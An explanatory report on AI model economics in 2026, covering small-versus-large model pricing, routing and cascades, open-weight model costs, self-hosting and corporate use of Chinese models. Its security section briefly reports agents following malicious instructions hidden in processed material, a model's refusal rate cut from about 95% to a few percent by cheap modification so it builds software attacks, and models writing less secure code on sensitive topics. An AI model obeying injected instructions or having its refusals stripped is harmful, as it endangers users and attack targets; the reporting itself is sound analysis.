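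The gap in scores is small partly because a large model that scores 95% leaves little room for one. GPT-5 mini scores only 3.5 points below GPT-5 on the mathematics test, but it makes about 65% more errors. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) give a more extreme example in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*. If a large model is right 99% of the time, a small model that keeps 95% of its score is right 94% of the time and makes nearly six times as many errors. High scores can't explain the small gap on SWE-bench, though, because GPT-5 failed a quarter of the tasks.

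Anthropic's previous small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, from October 2025, described its performance as close to that of the best models. Haiku solved 73.3% of SWE-bench Verified, matching a mid-sized model five months older. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, and its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* gives Haiku 17 points and the much larger Fable 53. Its *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, which uses another version of the index, gives Haiku 7 points, compared with a median of 44 for comparable models. Haiku was about a year old by then, so its age explains a lot of the gap, perhaps most of it.

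These comparisons are all between benchmarks, so they show that a few popular tests overstate how widely a small model can replace a large one. They don't show how users would judge the two in a blind comparison, which would test the charge directly.

### The leading companies' small and large models

By December 2026 the price gap between the largest and smallest models was much wider than in the GPT-5 family. The prices in the table come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and help pages, and from Anthropic and Google Cloud.

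| Company and model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Email reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 2.8 cents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.7 cents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.035 cents |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 2.8 cents |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.035 cents |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | 1.4 cents |
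| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.16 cents |

Luna and Haiku 5.5 cost an eightieth as much as their companies' largest models, while Google's small model costs about a ninth as much as its largest. A year earlier, Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times as much as Haiku 5.5. The reply costs about a sixth as much on Luna or Haiku 5.5 as Morgan Stanley's 2023 estimate for a Google search.

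The gap in running costs may be smaller than the gap in prices. If Astra's margin is 75%, a million output tokens on Astra cost OpenAI $10. If Luna's margin is the same, a million on Luna cost 12.5 cents, and the gap is 80-fold. If OpenAI instead sells Luna at cost to match its competitors, the gap is 20-fold. Luna and Haiku have identical prices, which is more likely to reflect competition than identical costs.

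Agents complicate the comparison because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. The 40-step task in the earlier table stays below that length and costs about 3.6 cents on Haiku if cached input gets the full 90% discount, compared with $2.09 on Astra. The 120-step task passes the limit after 46 steps and costs 83 cents, compared with $10 on Astra. Three separate 40-step tasks would cost 11 cents, so customers have a reason to follow Anthropic's advice and give Haiku short, well-defined pieces of a larger job. This works only if a person or a larger model can divide the job well.

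Price per token also doesn't account for how much a model writes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Haiku 4.5 cost $0.21 per task, while Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort setting cost $2.37, about 11 times as much. Fable scored its 53 points at its highest setting, which would have cost more. A cheap model can still score well, however. In a chart that Willison discusses, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 at about 3 cents a task, while several other models cost ten times as much and scored no higher.

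### The arithmetic of routing

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model judged able to handle it. Suppose a company sends 80% of its requests to a small model that costs a tenth as much as the large one. If its bill was $1 before, it is now:

> (0.2 × $1) + (0.8 × $0.10) = $0.28

Sending 80% of requests to a small model that costs a tenth as much as the large one saves 72%. An even cheaper small model would add little, because the other 20% of requests still cost 20 cents of every dollar originally spent. The saving would be 79% if the small model cost an eightieth as much as the large one, and 80% if it were free. To save more than that, the company has to send more requests to the small model.

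TechSpot and Tom's Hardware repeat a Wall Street Journal report that switching between models can cut costs by up to 95%. That is impossible if the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, since even moving every request to it saves only 90%. To reach 95%, a company could send only about 1% of requests to the large model if the small one costs a twenty-fifth as much, and just under 4% if it costs an eightieth as much. Some companies may need the large model that rarely, such as one whose service mostly sorts customer messages, but the figure is a ceiling for favourable cases.

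Hard requests also tend to be longer. If the hard 20% use five times as many tokens as the rest, the saving in the first example falls from 72% to 40%. Elbakoury and colleagues give an extreme case in which the large model costs 25 times as much per token and handles 2% of requests. Routing then cuts the bill 16.9-fold if all requests are equally long, but only 1.46-fold if the hard ones are 100 times as long. This is a realistic worry for services with agents, since a 40-step agent task costs about 80 times as much as an email reply. The tenfold saving in the title of Elbakoury and colleagues' paper comes from a worked example with invented prices and traffic.

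#### The cost of a wrong choice

Suppose 1,000 requests would cost $10 on the large model and $2.80 with routing, and the small model gives bad answers to 40 that the large one would have got right. If users notice and ask the large model instead, the bill rises by 40 cents and the saving is still 68%. If nobody notices, the saving is $7.20, or 18 cents per bad answer. A bad answer in a casual chat may well cost less than that, but a single wrong invoice in an accounts department could cost more than the whole saving.

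A high average accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one type of request. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a small model is right 99% of the time but fails every question about one kind of drug interaction. A company that required only 99% of the large model's quality could send every request to the small model without noticing these failures. They suggest setting separate quality targets for important groups of requests, or using a fixed rule to send such questions to the large model.

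The router also has to tell easy requests from hard ones. Suppose the small model is right 90% of the time, the large one 99%, and the company wants 98%. A router that can't tell requests apart has to choose at random and send 89% of them to the large model. If the large model costs 25 times as much, this saves about 11% compared with using it for every request. Length is a poor guide to difficulty. "Is this contract valid?" is short but may require legal expertise, while pulling every email address out of a long document is easy.

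### Cascades

A cascade sends every request to the small model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to the large model if the answer fails, so it doesn't have to predict which requests are easy. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and 80% of its answers pass, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the large model's, a saving of 70%. The company pays for both models on the failures, which also take longer. A two-step cascade saves money only if the share of answers that pass is higher than the small model's cost as a share of the large model's, which is 10% here.

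FrugalGPT, a 2023 system by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford University, made cascades well known with the claim that a cascade could match GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. The models and prices it used are no longer current.

The quality of a cascade depends on how well it checks the small model's answers. A program can confirm that the model found a date and a total on an invoice, but it would also accept a wrong total. If the check accepts almost everything, the cascade looks very cheap while its answers get worse. Cascades suit programming better because they can run the code against tests, although code that passes can still be wrong.

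GitHub applied the idea to programming in September 2026. Its research preview, HydraFusion, can use different models to draft, review and revise code, or pass the work to a stronger model when a simpler route isn't good enough (Mitchell, 2026, *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding*).

### What routers achieve in tests

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on the same questions and models. Its cost comparison used 13 well-known models from 8 providers and over 12,000 questions from 10 benchmarks. The best routers matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at up to 31.7% lower cost. When cost was ignored, the best routers beat GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%.

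Several routers failed to match GPT-5 at any price. FrugalGPT and another system that chooses between two models struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, the marketplace whose prices Du collected, has a router that scored 24.7% below GPT-5, though it chose from its own, larger list of models. Avengers-Pro, the router that did best, groups similar questions and looks up which models have done well on each group. Simple methods like this may do nearly as well as complicated ones because much of the gain comes from telling apart broad subjects, such as mathematics and programming.

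A chat service could probably save more than 31.7%. Li and colleagues left out tests that the models had nearly mastered, so their questions include few of the easy requests that make routing worthwhile. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates the upper limit by assuming a perfect router that always predicts correctly which model will answer correctly. On average, this router matches the best model's quality at 85% lower cost. The tests were different, so the gap between 32% and 85% is only a rough measure of how much better routers could get. Routers may fall short partly because they waste money by preferring the stronger model, a problem that *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines.

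### The router in ChatGPT

The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behavior. Once users reached their limits, it sent their requests to smaller versions of the models, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*.

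Users complained almost at once. The Decoder reported that some found the router's choices opaque and unreliable, and suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Fortune (2025) that he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models. Within days OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router, brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users, and let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

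The router made ChatGPT more expensive to run, so the suspicion about costs was largely wrong. Few people had selected a reasoning model before the router was introduced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). If the same percentages applied to messages, and each reasoning reply cost 17 times as much as an ordinary one, as in the email example, the average cost of a message would have risen by over 80% for free users and more than doubled for Plus subscribers.

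On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed its automatic model router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The Decoder cites a person familiar with the matter who said that slow reasoning answers had reduced the number of daily users. All three explanations could be true. The change also ended a safety measure that had sent messages showing signs of distress to models designed to handle them, though OpenAI said the new default model did better on its safety tests.

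Since August 2026, free users have had Luna as their default model, with a Think button that makes it reason for longer, so they now decide which questions need more reasoning. Plus and Pro subscribers have a slider that sets how much Sol thinks. In both cases, the user changes how much one model writes, instead of a router choosing the model.

OpenAI also removed the limit on free text chats, but kept free users' limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Axios gives Luna's price after the July cut as 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At that list price, the email reply costs 0.08 cents, and a free user who sent 26 such messages a week would cost $1.08 a year, compared with the estimate of $7 for 2025. Real conversations cost more because they are often longer and use tools. OpenAI charges API customers a cent for each web search, over 12 times the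 price of the reply.

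## Open-weight models: prices, quality and the cost of hosting them

Only OpenAI and its partners can sell access to Luna, so outsiders can't tell how much its price exceeds the cost of running it. With an open-weight model, anyone who can rent enough GPUs can download the weights and sell access to the same model, so a host that charges much more than its serving cost will lose customers to a cheaper one.

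In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) compared open and closed models on OpenRouter. Sixteen hosts sold DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

An open-weight model is no cheaper to run than a closed one of the same size and design, but users pay less because the host's price doesn't have to cover the developer's costs. Suppose serving a model costs 30 cents per million tokens and training it cost $100 million. If customers use 100 trillion tokens over the model's life, the developer has to charge $1.30 per million to break even. A host that downloaded the weights for free can charge 35 cents and still make a profit.

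### Prices and scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks the largest open models on one index. These are some of its figures from November 2026. Each model has a single price per million tokens, probably an average of the input and output prices.

| Model | Developer | Score | Active parameters | All parameters | Price | Offers from hosts |
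|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 341 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | $1.54 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 324 | 16 billion | 552 billion | $0.18 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 323 | 40 billion | 753 billion | $0.90 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 320 | 6 billion | 180 billion | $0.09 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 319 | 18 billion | 320 billion | $0.10 | 26 |
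| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 318 | 95 billion | 2.4 trillion | $1.18 | 4 |

Prices roughly follow the amount of computing. Kimi K3.1 Pro does 6.5 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and costs 8.6 times as much. One exception is MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi. It has about as many active parameters as GLM-5.3 and a similar score but costs a fifth as much, even with only four hosts. Either competition hasn't yet pushed GLM-5.3's price down to its cost, or Xiaomi is selling MiMo below cost.

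Averaging the closed models' list prices in a similar way, with three input tokens for every output token, gives $16 per million tokens each for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, $8 for Gemini 4 Argon and $4 for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each cost 20 cents, about the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These comparisons would shift somewhat if Artificial Analysis weights the tokens differently, but the open models are clearly cheaper than the large closed models and hardly cheaper than the small ones.

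Luna has cost this little only since September. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek charged 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

OpenAI has also published open-weight models, but they are too small for this ranking. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model (quoted in Willison, 2025), but placed it behind DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen model, both much larger.

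### How far open models trail

The best open models of April 2026 scored close to the best closed ones on an earlier Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 and a Xiaomi model 54 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, compared with 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 for the leading Google and Anthropic models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its later estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months in September for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October for cybersecurity.

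The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found the model about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used problems that developers could not have trained on.

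| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Repairing software, SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Translating programs into another language (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 (mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% | not compared |

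DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on the unpublished one. The gap may have grown partly because the unpublished test is harder and leaves more room for differences, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost much less ground than V4 Pro between the two tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in July. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public test and 42% on the unpublished one, against 87% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win, but anyone can download the open models and check its results on the public tests.

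The quality gap between open and closed models may be closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each generation. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Among the models built for agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the study's combined measure, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better software and to how easily a model can be trained to do well on public tests.

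An eight-month lag would account for part of the discount even if nobody published weights. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, which is about three- to fivefold in eight months. Customers could therefore get some of the savings of an open model by using a newer, smaller closed one.

### What buyers chose in 2025

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on graduate-level science questions. Open models still handled only 21% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue.

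Customers used GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, even though GPT-4.1 cost more and scored lower. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and scored 75% on the science questions and 52% on programming problems. GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% and 46%.

Nagle and Yue estimated what buyers would have saved if they had replaced each closed model with a cheaper, higher-scoring open model wherever one existed. Average prices would have fallen by 71%, and average scores would have risen by 14%. They applied the percentage saved to an estimated $35.1 billion market for models sold through APIs and put the missed savings for 2025 at $24.8 billion.

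That total is rough because OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. The calculation also assumes that the open model would have used the same number of tokens. Nagle and Yue point out that buyers could have saved some of the money by switching to newer closed models. When they instead removed the open models from the calculation, spending rose by only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion.

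The paper lists possible reasons why buyers stayed with closed models but doesn't establish which mattered most. Benchmarks may miss things like reliability, and a company may have spent months adjusting its prompts to one model. A large supplier also gives buyers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Other buyers may not have known about the alternatives, or may have believed that an open model would expose their data.

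The preference of SemiAnalysis's staff supports the first explanation. So does Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), which argues that closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores, particularly for people who keep giving them new kinds of problems.

Buyers on OpenRouter have since shifted heavily toward open models. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, had earlier put these models at a steady share of about 30% of tokens, but the investor Tunguz found that they had reached 69% in 2026. Such a quick change suggests that habit and ignorance partly explained the earlier share, though open models had also improved. Open models still earn much less than their share of tokens implies. At 2025 average prices, 69% of tokens would bring in only about 22% of revenue.

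### The cost of a finished task

A low price per token saves money only if the model doesn't use many more tokens or fail more often:

> cost per finished task = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In August 2025 Nous Research, which itself develops open models, published a comparison of how many tokens different models used on the same questions. Open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. If an open model uses 1.5 times as many tokens, the customer saves 85% when its price per token is a tenth of the closed model's, but only 25% when it is half. If it uses 4 times as many, the customer pays twice as much for the half-price model as for the closed one.

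CAISI found such a reversal the following month. Across 13 tests, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model and performed at a similar level. By May 2026, CAISI's results were better for DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so its figures exclude the cost of failed attempts.

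The price lists explain part of that spread:

| Per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

On the email reply in the earlier examples, V4 Pro costs 0.35 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 0.30 cents. On the 40-step agent task, which mostly rereads cached text, V4 Pro costs 24 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 28 cents. If V4 Pro needed 18% more tokens of every kind for the agent task, it would no longer be cheaper.

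Kimi K3's measured cost can depend heavily on the test. *Kimi K3 vs Claude, GPT-5 & Gemini* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, puts it at about $0.94 per completed task, roughly half the $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of $10.57 per task on its AA-Briefcase test, about ten times the cost of Moonshot's previous model. Kimi K3 was among the most expensive models on that test, partly because its tokens cost more and partly because it wrote more of them.

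Failures also take up people's time. According to CAISI's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and V4 Pro solved 73.6%. If each bug takes the same tokens as the 40-step task, and cached input on Opus costs a tenth of the ordinary price, 100 bugs cost $178 on Opus and $24 on V4 Pro. V4 Pro saves $154 but leaves 13 or 14 more bugs unsolved, so it saves about $11 for each extra failure. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, that pays for less than six minutes of work. If a programmer needs longer than that to notice and fix each failure, Opus is cheaper overall.

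A company whose tests catch the failures could send them to Opus, as in the cascades described earlier, and keep most of the saving.

### Running an open model on rented machines

Customers can also run the model themselves instead of paying a host. Whether this saves money depends mostly on how busy the machines are.

Take the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits on two H100s, which cost $4 an hour. Fully loaded, they produce about 27 million output tokens an hour, at 15 cents per million. Suppose a host sells the same model's output for 40 cents, and ignore the cost of input on both sides. The break-even point is then:

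> hardware utilisation = cost at full load ÷ host's price = $0.15 ÷ $0.40 = 37.5%

| Hardware utilisation | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.15 |
| 69% | $0.22 |
| 37.5% | $0.40 |
| 24% | $0.63 |
| 5% | $3.00 |

An office that works 40 hours a week uses its machines for at most 24% of the week, so it pays more than the host charges even if it keeps them fully used during those hours. A host avoids this by serving customers in different industries and time zones. If the office rented the machines only during working hours and used 69% of their capacity, it would pay 22 cents per million tokens. But if it had to pay $3.90 per GPU-hour for that flexibility, the top of the range that Kobrosly found, it would pay 42 cents and save nothing.

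An engineer also has to keep the system running. If that takes 80 hours a month at $120 an hour, it adds $9,600 to a machine rental of $2,880. At 69% utilisation, each pair of H100s saves about $2,400 a month compared with paying the host. The company would therefore need four pairs to cover the engineer's time, and enough work to keep them at that utilisation, which is about 53 billion output tokens a month or 106 million email replies.

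Self-hosting is even harder to justify for the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Holding them takes at least 18 H100s and leaves almost no memory for users' caches. At $2 per GPU-hour, those GPUs cost about $26,000 a month, enough to buy nearly 17 billion tokens from a host.

Self-hosting an open model can be cheaper than using an expensive closed one even if the machine is mostly idle. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so a machine that costs 15 cents per million at full load breaks even at a utilisation of 1.5%. Against GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents, it has to be busy 30% of the time. Arguments for self-hosting often use the comparison with expensive models, but most of that saving comes from switching models, and the company could get it by buying the open model from a host.

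Companies may still have good reasons to run their own machines. They may want to keep data on their own systems, or have trained a model further on their own examples, so no host offers it.

### Models on the user's own device

A phone or laptop can run a small open model without a provider. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. If sending data costs one cent per gigabyte, the developer pays 4 cents to supply each copy and nothing for the replies it generates. For the developer, such a model is again like Shapiro and Varian's information goods.

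When a model runs on the user's own device, the user pays for the device and the electricity. A laptop that draws 60 watts and produces 20 tokens a second takes 25 seconds to generate a 500-token reply. It uses about 0.4 watt-hours, nearly twice as much as the median Gemini prompt in Google's study, but the electricity costs less than a hundredth of a cent. On a phone, battery life and memory matter more than the electricity bill.

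Large models can also run at home, but the hardware is expensive. In November 2025 Willison reported that a developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, generating 15 tokens a second. The computers cost about $9,500 each, so if they ran day and night for three years, the hardware alone would cost $13 per million tokens. Hosts now sell the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro for $1.54 per million tokens, because they can batch hundreds of users together and a home computer usually serves one.

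Small models are good enough for many single questions. *Intelligence per Watt*, a November 2025 study by researchers at Stanford University and the AI company Together AI, used a million chat and reasoning questions to test over 20 models that can run on personal computers. The share of questions that such models could handle rose from 23% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. The study also found that chips in personal devices were less efficient than data-centre chips running the same model.

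The questions were all single exchanges, and agents make much greater demands on a device. The 40-step task has 88,000 tokens of history by its last step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KV cache for that history would take about 12 gigabytes, three times as much as the 4-bit model and more than most phones could spare. One commenter on *How far behind are open models?* sometimes programs with a local 27-billion-parameter Qwen model despite having access to Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller model needs close supervision, which the commenter finds useful for keeping track of the code.

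Devices can therefore take over the short questions that are cheapest for a provider to serve. At Luna's list price, writing an email reply on the user's phone instead of in the data centre saves the provider at most 0.035 cents. That would still add up for a service with hundreds of millions of free users, but it does little to reduce the cost of agents.

### Companies that switched

The best-documented cases come from a congressional investigation of Chinese models in American products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies told the investigators. Airbnb has adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. Its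 use of that model became public only after an outside developer recognised it. The food delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost it at least $5,000 in computing.

These figures show how much the companies use the models, but not how much they saved or whether the quality of the answers changed. The House investigators saw some internal evaluations and name price as a main reason for adoption, but the published accounts do not include bills from before and after a switch.

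If each of Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges were the size of the email reply, they would cost roughly $2,240 a day on GPT-6.2 Astra, $28 on GPT-6 Luna and $11 on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Replacing Astra with Qwen would save over $800,000 a year, while replacing Luna would save about $6,400. A dedicated pair of H100s would cost $96 a day, more than Luna, and be busy only 6% of the time. Real support conversations are probably much longer, which would make dedicated machines more competitive. Airbnb began using Qwen before the 2026 price cuts, when the saving over small closed models may have been larger.

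Cursor's reason for switching is clearer, since adapting an open base model spares it the markup it paid as a reseller. It now has to pay for additional training and hardware, but it has enough customers to keep the hardware busy.

Demand for hosted open models is large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

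### Security objections

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of that investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

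The comparison with equipment on a cell tower is weaker because models can be easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model deep inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost at once. The chairmen reply that companies can adapt models, rename them and build them into other products until nobody can trace where they came from, as nearly happened with Composer 2.

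Whether Chinese models send data to China, a common worry, depends on who runs them. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app or API sends their text to DeepSeek, while a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server doesn't have to. Nagle and Yue say one reason buyers avoid open models is that they confuse foreign models with foreign hosts. According to Enterprise DNA, Airbnb told CNBC that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

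Hosting a model on an American server doesn't remove whatever its developer trained into the weights. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CAISI found in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried took control of it, though it gave way sooner than closed American models when CAISI developed attacks specifically against it. A company running an agent on its customers' accounts should weigh this risk alongside the model's price.

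The committees' most serious evidence concerns hacking. Z.ai's newest model can build complete attacks on software by itself, and its refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400. This evidence bears on whether powerful weights should be published at all, because stopping DoorDash from using such a model would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

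The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who thinks the report matters because it shows the danger of the United States failing to compete seriously in low-cost open models. In the ranking the committees reviewed, the top American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A ban would cost companies less now than a year ago, since Luna and Haiku 5.5 cost about as much as the cheaper Chinese models, but it would leave them dependent on prices that only OpenAI and Anthropic control.

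### Who pays for the next open model

Competition between hosts keeps prices low by leaving almost nothing for the model's developer. Under the most permissive licences, hosts owe the developer no money. If they paid a 10% royalty on tokens that sell for 18 cents per million, a developer would need 5.6 quadrillion tokens to recover $100 million of training costs. Fireworks, which processes 40 trillion tokens a day across all the models it offers, would take about 139 days to process that many.

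Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, used data on the Hugging Face repository to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. They explain the rest by long-term gains, in which outside developers learn things from an open model that help its owner improve the next one, which then attracts more users.

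That can work only while somebody covers the losses. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it can still raise money by selling shares. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It also says they gained some of their ability by secretly collecting the outputs of American models. If so, American companies bore part of the cost of developing the Chinese models, and stopping this collection would make it more expensive for Chinese developers to catch up.

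Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months later. Some developers are already looking for more revenue, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as the closed Gemini 4 Neon. According to IntuitionLabs, Moonshot had not yet published the weights. A developer can charge a closed model's price for as long as it holds back the weights.

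The committee adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The weights already published would remain available despite such restrictions or a shortage of money. Hosts could keep selling GLM-5.3 at close to its serving cost, and newer chips would make it cheaper to serve. But GLM-5.3 is already several months behind the closed models, and it would fall further behind with each closed release that no open-weight model matched.
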